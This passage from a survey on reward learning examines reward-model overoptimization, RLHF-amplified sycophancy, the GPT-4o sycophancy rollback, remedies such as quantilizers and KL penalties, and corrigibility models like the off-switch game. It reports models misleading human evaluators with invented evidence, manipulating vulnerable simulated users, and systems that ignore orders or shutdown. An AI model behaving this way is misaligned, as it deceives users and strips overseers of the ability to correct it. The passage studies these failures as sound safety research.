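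They increased the pressure in two ways, by raising n in best-of-n selection and by running reinforcement learning for longer. If d is the square root of the KL divergence from the starting policy, and the starting policy's gold score is 0, these curves fit the results:

- best-of-n: gold score = d × (a − b × d)
- reinforcement learning: gold score = d × (a − b × ln d)

The constants a and b depend on the reward model and the method. With both methods, the gold score rises, peaks and then falls. The best-of-n curve returns to zero at twice the distance of its peak, or four times the KL divergence. KL divergence grows only with the logarithm of n, so if the peak came at 1,000 candidates, the curve would reach zero at about 50 billion. Reinforcement learning can move the policy much further from its starting point, because each training step builds on the last. Gao and colleagues chose the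 best-of-n formula using values of n up to 1,000, and it correctly predicted the results up to 60,000.

Larger reward models had a smaller b, so their gold scores peaked higher and later in optimization. The size of the language model being optimized mattered less. A 6-billion-parameter model gained less from optimization than a 1.2-billion-parameter one because it started with a higher gold score, but its score peaked at almost the same KL divergence. This similarity is mildly reassuring about more capable systems, though only two sizes were compared.

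Independent, normally distributed noise alone would not make quality fall, so Gao and colleagues attribute the fall mainly to extremal errors, such as the proxy continuing to reward length beyond the point where it helps.

The errors in these proxies come from limited data and small networks, not from human bias, because the gold model is right by definition and the labels match its preferences exactly. Gao and colleagues call this the main limitation of their work, since real labels can also differ from what people want, and they cite Armstrong and Mindermann on the harder versions of that problem. The curves from Gao and colleagues are therefore evidence about how reward error affects outcomes, but not about how a wrong model of humans affects the reward.

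Later studies extend the result to other methods and newer models. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) covers methods that train on comparisons without a separate reward model. The curve found for reinforcement learning also fits these methods, with GPT-4's judgements used as a proxy for true quality.

Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, repeated the experiment with a 70-billion-parameter gold model and proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion parameters. They trained the proxies on between 600 and 300,000 comparisons and selected from up to 8,192 candidates. The peak gold score rose roughly in line with √(ln M), where M is the number of comparisons. This growth is very slow, with √(ln M) rising by only 40 per cent between 600 and 300,000 comparisons. For the smallest proxy, ln M fitted about equally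 well. The pattern held when they added random mistakes that changed a third of the labels.

Aouad and colleagues also prove a limit on the gain in a simplified model where the quality of answers follows a bell curve with standard deviation σ:

gain ≤ σ × √(2 × min(K, ln(1 + 2pM))).

Here K is the largest KL divergence allowed, and p is the share of all possible answers that are relevant to a given prompt. The best of n draws from a bell curve is about √(2 ln n) standard deviations above average. M comparisons give information about at most 2M answers. Once K exceeds ln(1 + 2pM), more optimization can't raise this limit.

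Their proof also shows when quality should level off rather than fall. It uses an ideal proxy, which scores each answer at its expected quality given the labels. With this proxy, the expected true quality of any answers a system selects equals their expected proxy score, so further optimization never lowers it. This holds even when labels are noisy, if the learner models the noise correctly. A fall in average quality therefore suggests some other flaw, such as a badly fitted network or a wrong assumption about the raters.

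### How biased raters are

Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, looked for bias in 15,000 comparisons from a public dataset. They had GPT-4 describe each pair of answers by 23 features and estimated how each feature affected the rater's choice. Any one feature changed the probability that a rater preferred an answer by at most about 6 percentage points. Matching the user's beliefs was among the features with the largest effects, but raters also favoured truthful answers.

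Other measurements suggest a bias of similar size. In *PRISM-X* (2026), a higher sycophancy score multiplied an answer's odds of being ranked best by 1.18, which would turn an even choice between two answers into a 54 per cent preference. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (2026) found that preferred answers were only somewhat more validating on average, and that the difference varied across three datasets. The difference was often largest where agreement was appropriate, so some of the apparent preference for flattery is good judgement.

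Raters also tend to choose longer answers, according to studies collected in *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026). They tend to choose more confident answers too. *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard* (2023) varied how assertive answers were and found that assertiveness also distorted raters' judgements of how many errors the answers contained. There is only preliminary evidence that RLHF then makes models more assertive.

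Strong optimization can turn a slight preference into a large change in behaviour. In the idealized version of RLHF, training multiplies each answer's starting probability by e^(k × reward), where k sets the optimization pressure, and then rescales the results to add up to 1. Suppose 20 per cent of a model's answers to some question flatter the user, and all the answers are otherwise equally good. If people prefer the flattering answers at odds of 1.18 to 1, those answers get an extra reward of ln 1.18, or about 0.17.

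| Pressure (k) | Share of flattering answers |
|---|---|
| 0 | 20% |
| 1 | 23% |
| 10 | 57% |
| 30 | 97% |

Even if every answer became flattering, the KL divergence from the starting policy would be only ln 5, or about 1.6, so a limit on KL divergence would have to be very tight to prevent this change. But in practice, answers also differ in other ways. If the flattering answers were wrong and raters gave correct answers an extra reward of more than 0.17, the same optimization would eliminate flattery.

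### Longer answers

*A Long Way to Go* (Singhal, 2023) compared models before and after RLHF in three settings and found that most of the increase in reward came from longer answers. Rewarding length alone reproduced most of RLHF's improvement on later evaluations.

This result is hard to interpret because the evaluations may share the raters' bias, or longer answers may really be better up to a point. *Reward Bias Substitution* reports that two methods of removing length bias more than doubled the failure rate on prompts where raters favour a longer answer, which suggests that raters are partly right to prefer longer answers. Strong optimization also exploits features other than length. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, a correction for length didn't stop quality from falling under heavy optimization, and may have made the fall worse.

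### Flattery under increasing pressure

Sharma and colleagues tested how sycophancy changes as optimization against a reward model increases. For each prompt, they sampled up to 32 answers from a version of Claude 1.3 and kept the one that scored highest under the reward model used to train Claude 2. That reward model was trained on human judgements of helpfulness and AI judgements of harmlessness. They measured three kinds of sycophancy: praising a text more when the user says they like it, giving an answer that the user suggests, and repeating a user's mistake about who wrote a poem.

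As n rose, the model adopted users' suggested answers less often and repeated their mistakes less often. But during the reinforcement learning that produced Claude 2, the model being trained repeated mistakes more often and tailored its praise more. The effect of optimization pressure therefore depended on the method and the starting model as well as on the reward.

Sharma and colleagues improved the reward model by adding a request for truthful answers to the start of each conversation it scored. Best-of-n selection then consistently reduced flattery more than it did with the original model.

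A harder test used 266 common misconceptions and a model prompted to agree with them convincingly. On the most difficult ones, the answer that the Claude 2 reward model scored highest out of 4,096 still endorsed the misconception about 75 per cent of the time, compared with about 25 per cent for an ideal reward model that always scores truthful answers higher. So in roughly half of these cases, a truthful answer was available but a flattering one scored higher. More human labels might not fix this, because crowd-workers also preferred the truth less reliably as the misconceptions got harder.

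Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, offer an explanation for such mixed results. They prove that optimization makes flattery more common on a prompt exactly when flattering answers have a higher average value of e^(k × reward) than answers that correct the user. Under light optimization, this reduces to whether flattering answers have a higher average reward. If the Bradley–Terry model fits the raters' choices, the difference in average reward has the same sign as the raters' average log-odds of preferring a flattering answer to a correcting one.

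To test the prediction, they took factual questions in which the user suggests a wrong answer or challenges the model's reply. For each prompt they generated 64 answers that agreed with the user and 64 that corrected the mistake, and scored them with public reward models. The agreeing answers had the higher average score on about 30 to 40 per cent of prompts. As n increased, agreeing answers became more common on those prompts and less common on the others, so averaging over all prompts would have hidden much of the effect.

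Results under light optimization don't always predict results under heavy optimization, because a few very high scores can reverse the effect. Shapira and colleagues prove that this can happen, and a simple example shows how. Suppose half of a model's answers correct the user and score 1. The other half agree with the user, and 99 per cent of these score 0, while the remaining 1 per cent are unusually convincing and score 5. Light optimization, with a k of 0.5, reduces the share of answers that agree from 50 to 40 per cent. With a k of 2, the share rises to 97 per cent, and almost all of these are the convincing answers.

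### Approval without correctness

Raters can also approve of wrong answers because they can't find the mistakes. Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, compared 7-billion-parameter models before and after RLHF on questions about long passages and on programming problems. They could check correctness automatically. They also paid people to judge whether the answers were correct, allowing 3 minutes for each question and 10 minutes for each program, and paid them more for correct judgements.

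For the questions, they used one reward model trained on evaluations of similar arguments and another trained on ordinary users' preferences. For programming, they rewarded any program that passed the two simplest tests, because evaluators in a pilot study usually ran two or three simple tests of their own. The last two columns of the table show how often people accepted a wrong answer on problems the model got wrong both before and after training.

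| Task and source of reward | Change in approval (percentage points) | Wrong answers accepted before RLHF | After RLHF |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions, evaluations of arguments | +6.0 | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Questions, users' preferences | +9.4 | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Programming, two simplest tests | +14.3 | 29.6% | 47.9% |

Correctness barely changed in any of the three cases. After training, the models defended wrong answers with more consistent arguments and more convincing invented evidence. Their incorrect programs were harder to read but often passed every test the evaluators wrote. The evaluators spent slightly longer on the programs than before and wrote slightly more tests, so they hadn't become lazier.

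Wen and colleagues also trained models with true correctness as the reward. Correctness improved, and the models misled people far less often, so the earlier results came from flaws in the reward rather than from reinforcement learning itself. The experiment compares only two levels of pressure, before and after training, so it can't show whether more pressure would have lowered correctness. The models are also small by current standards.

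A bias that affects very few people can still distort a system's behaviour. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams and Carroll (2024) trained language models on feedback from simulated users. Even when only 2 per cent of users were vulnerable to manipulation, the models learned to identify and manipulate them while behaving appropriately with everyone else. A check of average behaviour could easily miss this, as in the evening planner's casino example, where the average error was low. Because the users were simulated, the study doesn't show how often real people would respond in the same way.

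### The GPT-4o update

OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o on 25 April 2025 and began reversing it three days later because it had made ChatGPT noticeably more sycophantic. According to *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions.

Among other changes, the update had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that the changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. It also thinks user ratings probably amplified the shift, because they sometimes favour agreeable answers. In its first statement, which a forum user reposted as *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), the company said it had "focused too much on short-term feedback".

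The tests before release had looked good, but OpenAI's standard evaluations didn't measure sycophancy. A small group of users who tried the model seemed to like it. Although some expert testers thought the model felt slightly off, OpenAI released it because of the users' response. User approval was therefore both part of the reward and a test of the result, so the same bias could distort both.

The case shows that the problem can reach a widely used product. It is weak evidence about how optimization pressure affects quality, because OpenAI changed several things at once, called its explanation an early assessment, and published no measurements of quality at different levels of optimization.

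### Plateau, decline or collapse

True quality rose and then fell in Gao and colleagues' experiments, as it does on Karwowski and colleagues' path through the polytope. In Wen and colleagues' experiments it stayed about level, which is a catastrophe only in the mild sense. But people had also become worse at noticing the model's errors, which would make the reward harder to repair.

None of these studies found the unlimited loss that Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's theorem allows. Gao and colleagues' formulas do fall without limit as the KL divergence grows, but nobody has tested them that far. The absence of such loss is consistent with Kwa and colleagues' finding that two reward models appeared to have light tails. It may also be because the systems only wrote answers to fixed sets of prompts and couldn't acquire resources or create new options. Gao and colleagues warn that their curves may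 not hold for models that can deliberately manipulate the proxy.

In theory, too, a small bias does not always make quality fall. Suppose quality and flattery follow independent bell curves with the same spread, and raters score each answer by its quality plus 0.2 times its flattery. Best-of-n selection then achieves 98 per cent of the improvement in quality that unbiased raters would produce, whatever n is. As n grows, the answers become more flattering, but their quality also keeps rising. Quality can fall if extreme flattery makes answers worse, as when a model endorses a dangerous plan, and the reward model was trained on too few such answers to learn this.

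No published experiment seems to vary both the error in the human model and the optimization pressure. Sharma and colleagues compared several reward models at different values of n, but didn't vary the assumptions about raters used to train them. Shapira and colleagues varied n, but added mistaken beliefs to the prompts rather than biases to the labels. *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality* (2026) simulates biased raters and compares the usual human model, in which every choice is equally reliable, with one that gives less weight to choices that look biased. It uses the same training settings for both, so it doesn't test a range of pressures. Hong and colleagues varied the human model in gridworlds and Lunar Lander, but didn't strongly optimize the inferred rewards.

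Researchers could run the missing experiment with Gao and colleagues' method. They could add a known bias of adjustable strength to the gold model's labels, such as a preference for longer answers, and train reward models on the assumption that the labels contain all of that bias, half of it or none. Optimizing against each reward model with best-of-n sampling, over a wide range of n, would show whether answer quality peaks earlier or falls further as the assumption becomes less accurate.

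## Ways to limit the damage from an imperfect human model

Designers can reduce the error in the inferred reward by improving the human model or by collecting evidence that fewer reward functions can explain. They can also try to limit the regret caused by the remaining error, either by optimizing the inferred reward less hard or by having the system act cautiously while it is uncertain.

### Learning the bias from data

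In *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases*, Shah, Gundotra and colleagues (2019) trained a neural network to plan the way a person does. The network takes a map of the environment and a reward function, and returns the probability of each action. The learner infers the person's reward function by adjusting the one given to the network until the network's output matches what the person did.

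Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem shows that a learner cannot infer both how a person plans and what their rewards are from behavior alone, without further assumptions. Shah and colleagues assumed that a person plans in the same way in all similar environments, and tested two versions that each add one more assumption. In the first, the learner is given the person's rewards in some tasks. It trains a neural network to model the person's planning on 7,000 of these tasks, then uses it to infer the rewards in another 1,000. In the second, the learner is given no rewards, but the researchers assume that the person plans close to optimally. The network first learns optimal planning from simulated data, and the learner then adjusts the network and the rewards together to fit the person's behavior in 8,000 tasks.

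They tested both versions on twelve simulated people in random 14-by-14 grids. One planned perfectly and five had a bias, such as short-sightedness or overconfidence that a move would go as intended. The other six were copies of these with Boltzmann noise added. The table shows the true reward a system earned by optimizing the inferred reward, as a share of the maximum, averaged over each group.

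| Method | Without noise | With noise | All twelve |
|---|---|---|---|
| Network that assumes optimal planning | 87% | 47% | 67% |
| Network that assumes Boltzmann rationality | 75% | 85% | 80% |
| Learned planner, some rewards known | 87% | 92% | 90% |
| Learned planner, starting near optimal | 87% | 86% | 86% |
| Learned planner, no such start | 3% | 3% | 3% |
| Exact planner that assumes near-optimal planning | 96% | 48% | 72% |

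Learning the bias beat both fixed assumptions on average. Shah and colleagues nevertheless conclude that the loss from planning with a network outweighs this benefit, because an exact planner reached 98 per cent when the person planned perfectly, while their learned planners reached about 87. That comparison favours the exact planner, because its assumption was right for that person. Over all twelve people, the exact planner did worse than either successful learning method because it failed badly on some of the noisy ones.

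The fifth row is the most worrying because the version that didn't start near optimal planning predicted behaviour best, yet the reward it learned was almost worthless. For the perfect planner, it predicted 72 per cent of actions in new grids, compared with 62 and 64 per cent for the two successful versions. A designer who chose between these methods by their predictions would have picked the worst one. This supports Christiano's warning that predictive accuracy doesn't show which parts of behaviour are mistakes.

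The assumptions are also hard to meet outside a simulation. A bias inferred from one kind of task may not carry over to another. Someone who underestimates how long it takes to write a paper may judge driving times well. The tasks in which designers know a person's reward are mostly games and laboratory exercises.

### Watching people in several environments

In the three-place example, the learner could infer only one combination of the two rewards on the way through B. Suppose again that going straight to C earns nothing, that the two steps through B really earn 0 and 10, and that the person's discount factor is 0.90, so going through B is worth 9 to her.

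Now suppose the learner can also watch her in a version where she has to wait one extra step at B, and it knows that waiting itself earns nothing. Going through B is then worth 0.81 × 10, or 8.1. This gives the learner two equations:

- r₁ + 0.90r₂ = 9
- r₁ + 0.81r₂ = 8.1

Their only solution is the true one, 0 and 10, because a hidden shift that cancels over one step doesn't cancel over two. Even a learner that wrongly assumes a discount factor of 0.91 now infers about −1 and 11, whereas a single environment allowed −901 and 1,000. Detecting the wrong discount factor is harder. With a second extra step of waiting, the learner would predict a value of 7.28 when the true value is 7.29, so it would need a great deal of data to notice the difference.

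*Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* gives a procedure for choosing the environments. The learner first cycles through all the available environments until it has a rough estimate of the reward. It then calculates how much a demonstration in each environment would reveal about the parts of the reward that are still uncertain, and requests the next demonstration in the environment where it would reveal the most. With high probability, the largest loss in any available environment then shrinks roughly in inverse proportion to the number of demonstrations. The number of environments affects only the length of the first phase. A further loss can remain in an environment outside the set if some part of the reward matters there and no environment in the set reveals it.

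The researchers tested this with simulated experts in 100 random mazes. Choosing actively from the start reached the same accuracy with 20 demonstrations as cycling did with 100. The learner often chose mazes in which the expert couldn't reach any goal. The expert then wandered at random, which showed that she valued all the squares she could reach equally.

A bias can sometimes supply the same kind of information. In an example from Chan and colleagues, a rational person near a hole steps away from it regardless of how much the two rewards in the grid are worth. An optimist takes the risk and heads for the larger reward, so a learner can tell which one is larger. If the learner could remove the hole, it should be able to learn this from the rational person too.

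The procedure assumes that the learner knows which features matter, that the expert has the same reward everywhere, and that the learner knows how random her choices are. An appendix relaxes the last assumption. If her true β is ρ times the assumed one, she behaves like someone whose rewards are all ρ times as large. By the learner's standard, her behaviour then falls short of the best by at most (ρ − 1)² times a constant that depends on the environments and her reward. The bound is quadratic because small departures from the best policy barely reduce value.

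For example, suppose one option is worth 1 to her, the other is worth nothing, and the learner assumes a β of 1. If her true β is 0.9, she falls short by about 0.0010, and if it is 0.8, by about 0.0042. A wrong β causes a loss here, unlike in Skalse and Abate's analysis, because the total includes a bonus for randomness, so the reward's size relative to that bonus matters.

The quadratic bound covers only mistakes that make the expert appear to have a slightly different reward, which must be the same in every environment. A wrong discount factor generally fails this condition because it distorts a reward more when the delay is longer, so the bound is consistent with Skalse and Abate's theorem about discount factors.

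### Keeping every reward that fits

The methods so far still need a fairly detailed account of how people choose. Kim, Deshmukh and colleagues (2026), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator*, replace that account with one number for each person, an upper limit on how far their behaviour falls short of optimal. Given several people who share the same goals, the learner keeps every reward function under which each person stays within their limit and discards the rest.

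For the woman in the example, an evening is worth 3 if she walks, 6 if she goes to a concert and 0 if she goes to the casino. Suppose she now walks on 40 per cent of evenings and goes to concerts on the other 60 per cent, for whatever reason. She averages 4.8, which is 1.2 below the best possible, and the designers correctly declare a limit of 1.2 on her shortfall. To put the candidate sets of values on a common scale, the three values in each set are made to add up to 9.

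| Candidate (walk, concert, casino) | Her shortfall (limit 1.2) | Shortfall of a friend who always goes to concerts (limit 0.5) | Kept? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3, 6, 0 (true) | 1.2 | 0 | Yes |
| 5, 4, 0 | 0.6 | 1 | No |
| 0, 3, 6 | 4.2 | 3 | No |
| 3, 3, 3 | 0 | 0 | Yes |

Adding people can only shrink the set of surviving rewards, and the true reward stays in it as long as every declared limit is correct. Kim, Deshmukh and colleagues prove that the best policy is close to optimal under the surviving rewards if some mixture of the people behaves almost optimally and has a low limit. This can also happen when nobody is nearly optimal, provided every badly wrong reward violates someone's limit. Rewards that assign everything the same value always survive, so the learner picks the surviving reward under which the demonstrators outperform some policy known to be worse by the largest margin.

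In one experiment, twenty simulated people crossed a grid with twenty portals, each of whom could use only one portal. A standard likelihood method learned a reward that favoured the common routes that ignored the portals. Under that reward, the truly best policy scored 0.56 below the apparent best with one demonstrator and 0.55 below with twenty. For the new method, the gap fell from 0.39 to 0.04. These gaps are in learned reward, so they don't measure the true reward a person would lose. In a second experiment, five simulated demonstrators could each use one of five arithmetic tools. A small language model trained by the new method preferred a correct answer to a nearly correct one 64 per cent of the time with one demonstrator and 75 per cent with all five.

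The weak point is the declared limit. A limit of 1 instead of 1.2 would have excluded the woman's true reward, and with a limit of 5, her evenings would have ruled out nothing in the table. It is also hard to see how anyone could know how far she falls short of the best without already knowing what she values. Kim, Deshmukh and colleagues suggest treating unknown limits as settings to tune, starting with loose ones and tightening them while checking performance. For human values, that check would need independent evidence of what people want.

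### Searching less hard

If the reward error can't be removed, the system can optimize the proxy less aggressively. Karwowski and colleagues' early stopping does this within a fixed environment, but it requires an upper bound on the angle between the proxy and the true reward. A quantilizer, which the AI safety researcher Jessica Taylor proposed in 2016, requires no information about the proxy's error. It starts from a trusted distribution of behaviour, such as what people ordinarily do, and ranks the options by proxy reward. It then samples from the top fraction q in proportion to the options' original probabilities.

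A quantilizer makes no option more than 1/q times as likely as it is under ordinary behaviour. Expected damage is therefore at most 1/q times as high, for any measure of damage that can't be negative. If ordinary behaviour causes an average of £2 of damage a day, a quantilizer with a q of 0.1 causes an average of at most £20 a day, even if the proxy ranks the most damaging options highest.

In the evening planner example, the woman again chooses her own evenings with a β of 1, and the proxy values the casino at 7 instead of 0. The quantilizer samples from her habits.

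| Fraction (q) | Chance of the casino | Average true reward |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.2% | 5.84 |
| 0.5 | 0.5% | 5.97 |
| 0.1 | 2.4% | 5.86 |
| 0.01 | 24% | 4.59 |
| 0.001 | 100% | 0 |

Best-of-n selection gave similar results because it can make an option at most n times as likely.

A quantilizer gives up most of the benefit of a powerful search. If people would think of a brilliant plan once in a million attempts, a quantilizer with a q of 0.01 chooses it at most once in 10,000. It can never choose a plan that the trusted distribution excludes. The guarantee weakens if the system quantilizes each step separately. With a q of 0.1, ten steps could multiply the expected harm from a particular sequence by ten billion. Sampling whole plans keeps the factor at 10, but designers need a trusted distribution over whole plans. Ordinary behaviour may stop being safe when many copies of a system adopt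 it. A bank could fail if a million customers emptied their accounts on the same day, even though one customer doing so is harmless.

Developers more often penalize KL divergence from a starting policy. The system maximizes the proxy reward minus λ times that divergence. This produces the same reweighting as in the idealized version of RLHF, with k equal to 1/λ, so a larger λ keeps the system closer to the starting policy.

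Unlike a quantilizer, a KL penalty responds to the size of the proxy's error. With a λ of 1, the woman goes to the casino on 0.7 per cent of evenings if the learner values it at 7, and on more than 99.9 per cent if the learner values it at 20. A quantilizer with a q of 0.1 sends her there on 2.4 per cent of evenings in either case, because it uses only the proxy's ranking of the options. This sensitivity helps when the proxy is right, since a system with a KL penalty can take up a rare option that is far better than the rest.

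A fixed limit on KL divergence is also looser than it may seem. A limit of 0.5 allows the casino's share to rise from 0.2 per cent to about 15 per cent, whereas a quantilizer whose divergence can't exceed 0.5 raises it only to 0.4 per cent. Kwa and colleagues showed that if the proxy's errors are heavy-tailed, even a tiny divergence permits an enormous proxy reward with no real gain.

### Acting on a set of possible rewards

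To guard against having the wrong reward, a system can keep several candidate rewards and choose a policy that does tolerably under all of them. Worst-case optimization scores each policy under every candidate and picks the policy with the highest minimum score. If the true reward is among the candidates, the person gets at least that minimum.

Suppose the two candidates for the woman's evenings are (3, 6, 0) and (5, 4, 0). Concerts every evening would earn 6 under the first and 4 under the second. Alternating walks and concerts would earn 4.5 under both, so the worst-case rule selects alternating. Compared with concerts every evening, this raises the guaranteed result from 4 to 4.5 but lowers the average over the two candidates from 5 to 4.5.

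The result then depends heavily on which candidates are in the set. Suppose a third, absurd candidate gives 1 for the casino and nothing for anything else. The worst-case rule now sends her to the casino on 82 per cent of evenings, because any policy without the casino earns zero under the new candidate. Minimizing the largest *regret* is more sensible. A policy that ignores the casino loses at most 1 under the absurd candidate, so this rule sends her there on only about 5 per cent of evenings. Neither rule helps if the set contains every reward that fits her behaviour under some bias, since that set includes the negative of her true reward. Worst-case methods therefore need something like the feasible reward sets to narrow the candidates first.

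Inverse reward design infers a set of candidate rewards from one that a designer has already written. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, who proposed it in 2017, treat the written reward as a proxy that gives evidence about what the designer wants, based on the environments the designer had in mind. They assume that designers are Boltzmann-rational, so they are more likely to choose a proxy if a system optimizing it would earn more true reward in those environments. The system uses this assumption to infer which true rewards are plausible, and then plans cautiously.

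Suppose the designers of the evening planner set a reward of 3 for a walk, 6 for a concert and 7 for the casino, but tested it only in a town without a casino. The casino's value had no effect on the tests, so the designers would have been equally likely to choose 7, 0 or −50. The planner therefore learns nothing from the 7 and remains as unsure about the casino as before. If it is cautious, it will still choose concerts when it moves to a town with a casino.

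This addresses the problem of new options directly, but it makes the system avoid good new options as well as bad ones. The system also has to recognize that the casino is new. If its description of an evening covers only cost and excitement, it may treat the casino as an expensive concert. The method also relies on its own human model, which assumes that designers judge results well in the environments they test. If raters enjoy flattery during testing, inverse reward design will infer that they want it.

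### Whether an uncertain system accepts correction

Some researchers hope that doubt about the reward will also make a system accept correction. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues argued for this in 2017 using a model called the off-switch game. A robot is considering an action that it thinks is worth 10 to a person with probability 0.6 and −10 with probability 0.4. Acting at once is worth 2 on average, and switching itself off is worth 0. If the robot asks the person first, and she always knows what is good for her, she allows the action only when it is worth 10. Asking is therefore worth 6 on average, so the robot does better by leaving the decision to her.

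The result depends on what the robot believes about her. If she judges correctly with probability r, asking is worth 10r − 4. A robot that thinks she is right 80 per cent of the time expects 4 from asking, so it asks. One that thinks she is right only half the time expects 1, so it acts without her. A robot that is 99 per cent sure the action is good also acts without her, even if it thinks she is right 80 per cent of the time. *Human Control* (2023) similarly states that such agents may ignore instructions if the human is less rational or the prior is inaccurate.

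Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues studied a robot that learns from a series of orders and may disobey any of them in *Should Robots be Obedient?* (2017). When the person makes mistakes and the robot's model is right, a robot that infers her preferences does better than one that always obeys. As it learns, it disobeys more often, until it follows her orders only when they are the best ones. This disobedience benefits her only because the model is right.

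Milli and colleagues next gave the robot wrong models. A robot that used the single most likely reward took the same actions whatever level of rationality it assumed. A robot that averaged over all rewards, which is optimal with a perfect model, didn't have this protection. Leaving out features of the reward was worse, because the robot then obeyed less than it should have and could do worse than a robot that always obeyed. Adding unnecessary features made the robot more obedient, but it still did better than the one that always obeyed. They therefore recommend erring towards too many features, much as Freedman and colleagues recommend erring towards too large a set of options.

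Missing features lead to disobedience. Suppose a car's reward covers only price and time, and three routes cost £5, £10 and £15 and take 10, 20 and 30 minutes. The passenger orders the middle route because it runs along the sea. Whatever weights the car puts on price and time, one of the other routes is at least as good, so the car treats her order as a mistake and disobeys it.

A robot can also use such orders to detect the fault. If it infers the most likely reward from a single order, it should nearly always agree with that order, unless no reward it can represent makes the order best. Milli and colleagues had the robot obey for the first ten rounds and count how often its inference from one order would have led it to comply. If the count was too low, the robot kept obeying. In simulations with missing features, this robot did better than one without the check, and it did just as well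 when no features were missing.

Carey (2017), in *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework*, shows what can happen when an error goes unnoticed. A system chooses between a safe action worth 1 and a risky one worth 2 − 52θ, where θ is equally likely to be 0 or 1 and only the person knows which. The risky action is therefore worth either 2 or −50, and her orders should tell the system which. But there is a 10 per cent chance that a programming error has turned the minus sign into a plus. The faulty system calculates that the risky action is worth either 2 or 54. It is still uncertain about θ, but both values are greater than 1, so it will choose the risky action whatever she says.

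In 5 per cent of cases the system is faulty and θ is 1, which contributes −2.5 to her expected reward. She can gain at most 2 in the other cases, so she expects to lose overall whatever orders she gives. Adding a shutdown order doesn't help, because the faulty system has no reason to follow it. Hard-wiring the system to obey that order raises her expected reward to 0.9, but the loss returns if the system can avoid the situations in which the order works. Giving the system as much reward for shutting down as it expected to get otherwise works if avoiding the button would reduce its reward, but fails if avoiding it brings even a tiny gain.

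If the system had allowed for a wrong sign, her orders would have been informative again. Carey argues that this would require designers to anticipate everything that could matter, and that reasoning over all possible worlds and values is intractable. Armstrong and Mindermann's result also implies that a system that considered every combination of values and biases would learn nothing from being told to stop, since the order would fit a person who wants the opposite of what she says. The system therefore needs a set of hypotheses that includes the real person's values and biases but is narrow enough for it to distinguish between them from her behaviour.

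One correction may not be enough to change what a system does, even if its set of hypotheses is suitable. *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (2026) proves that a single action can't make a system certain of the true goal if the action is just as good under a rival goal, however reliable the person is. Suppose the system starts with a probability of 10 per cent on the true goal, under which the person's action is the only best one. If that action ties with one other for best under the rival goal, the probability rises only to 18 per cent. The system may then keep serving the rival goal even though the person acted correctly.

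A wrong model of human bias can block correction even when the code has no errors. After Alice has relaxed for six days, a learner whose model omits procrastination will infer with fair confidence that she doesn't care about her paper. If she then tells it to cancel tomorrow's outing so that she can write, it has some reason to treat the order as another of her random mistakes.

### What each remedy must know beforehand

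| Remedy | What designers must know | What can happen if they are wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Learning the bias | The person's reward in similar tasks, or that she is nearly optimal | Good predictions with a worthless reward |
| Choosing environments | The relevant features, and that she chooses in the same way everywhere | An error that more demonstrations don't remove |
| Feasible reward sets | A limit on each person's shortfall | The learner discards the true reward |
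| Quantilizer | Behaviour with a low average cost | Up to 1/q times the real average cost |
| KL penalty | A safe starting policy, and how large the proxy's errors can be | A rare, vastly overrated option takes over |
| Worst-case optimization | A set of rewards that contains the true one | No guarantee |
| Inverse reward design | Where and how the designers chose the proxy | Misplaced trust in the proxy, or needless caution |
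| Deference under uncertainty | Hypotheses that include her true values and reliability | The system overrides her |

The quantilizer is the only remedy whose guarantee requires no knowledge of the person's values or of how she errs, so it is the natural choice for designers who distrust their human model and need to do only somewhat better than ordinary behaviour. The other remedies can achieve more, but most replace the original assumption about human error with another assumption about the same person, which is progress only if the new assumption is easier to check. Knowing what someone wants in a few games is easier than knowing all her biases, but knowing how far her life falls short of the best possible is probably no easier.

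Designers can combine remedies that act on different steps, for example by using several environments to narrow the candidates and then quantilizing the inferred reward. The quantilizer's limit on expected harm would hold even if the inference had gone wrong, but it would still depend on the average harm from the trusted behaviour. Designers can estimate that average well from records for common harms, but poorly for rare ones. To be 95 per cent confident that a catastrophe happens less than once in a million actions, they would need about three million independent records with no catastrophe. With a q of 0.01, that evidence would guarantee only that the system causes one less than once in 10,000 actions.
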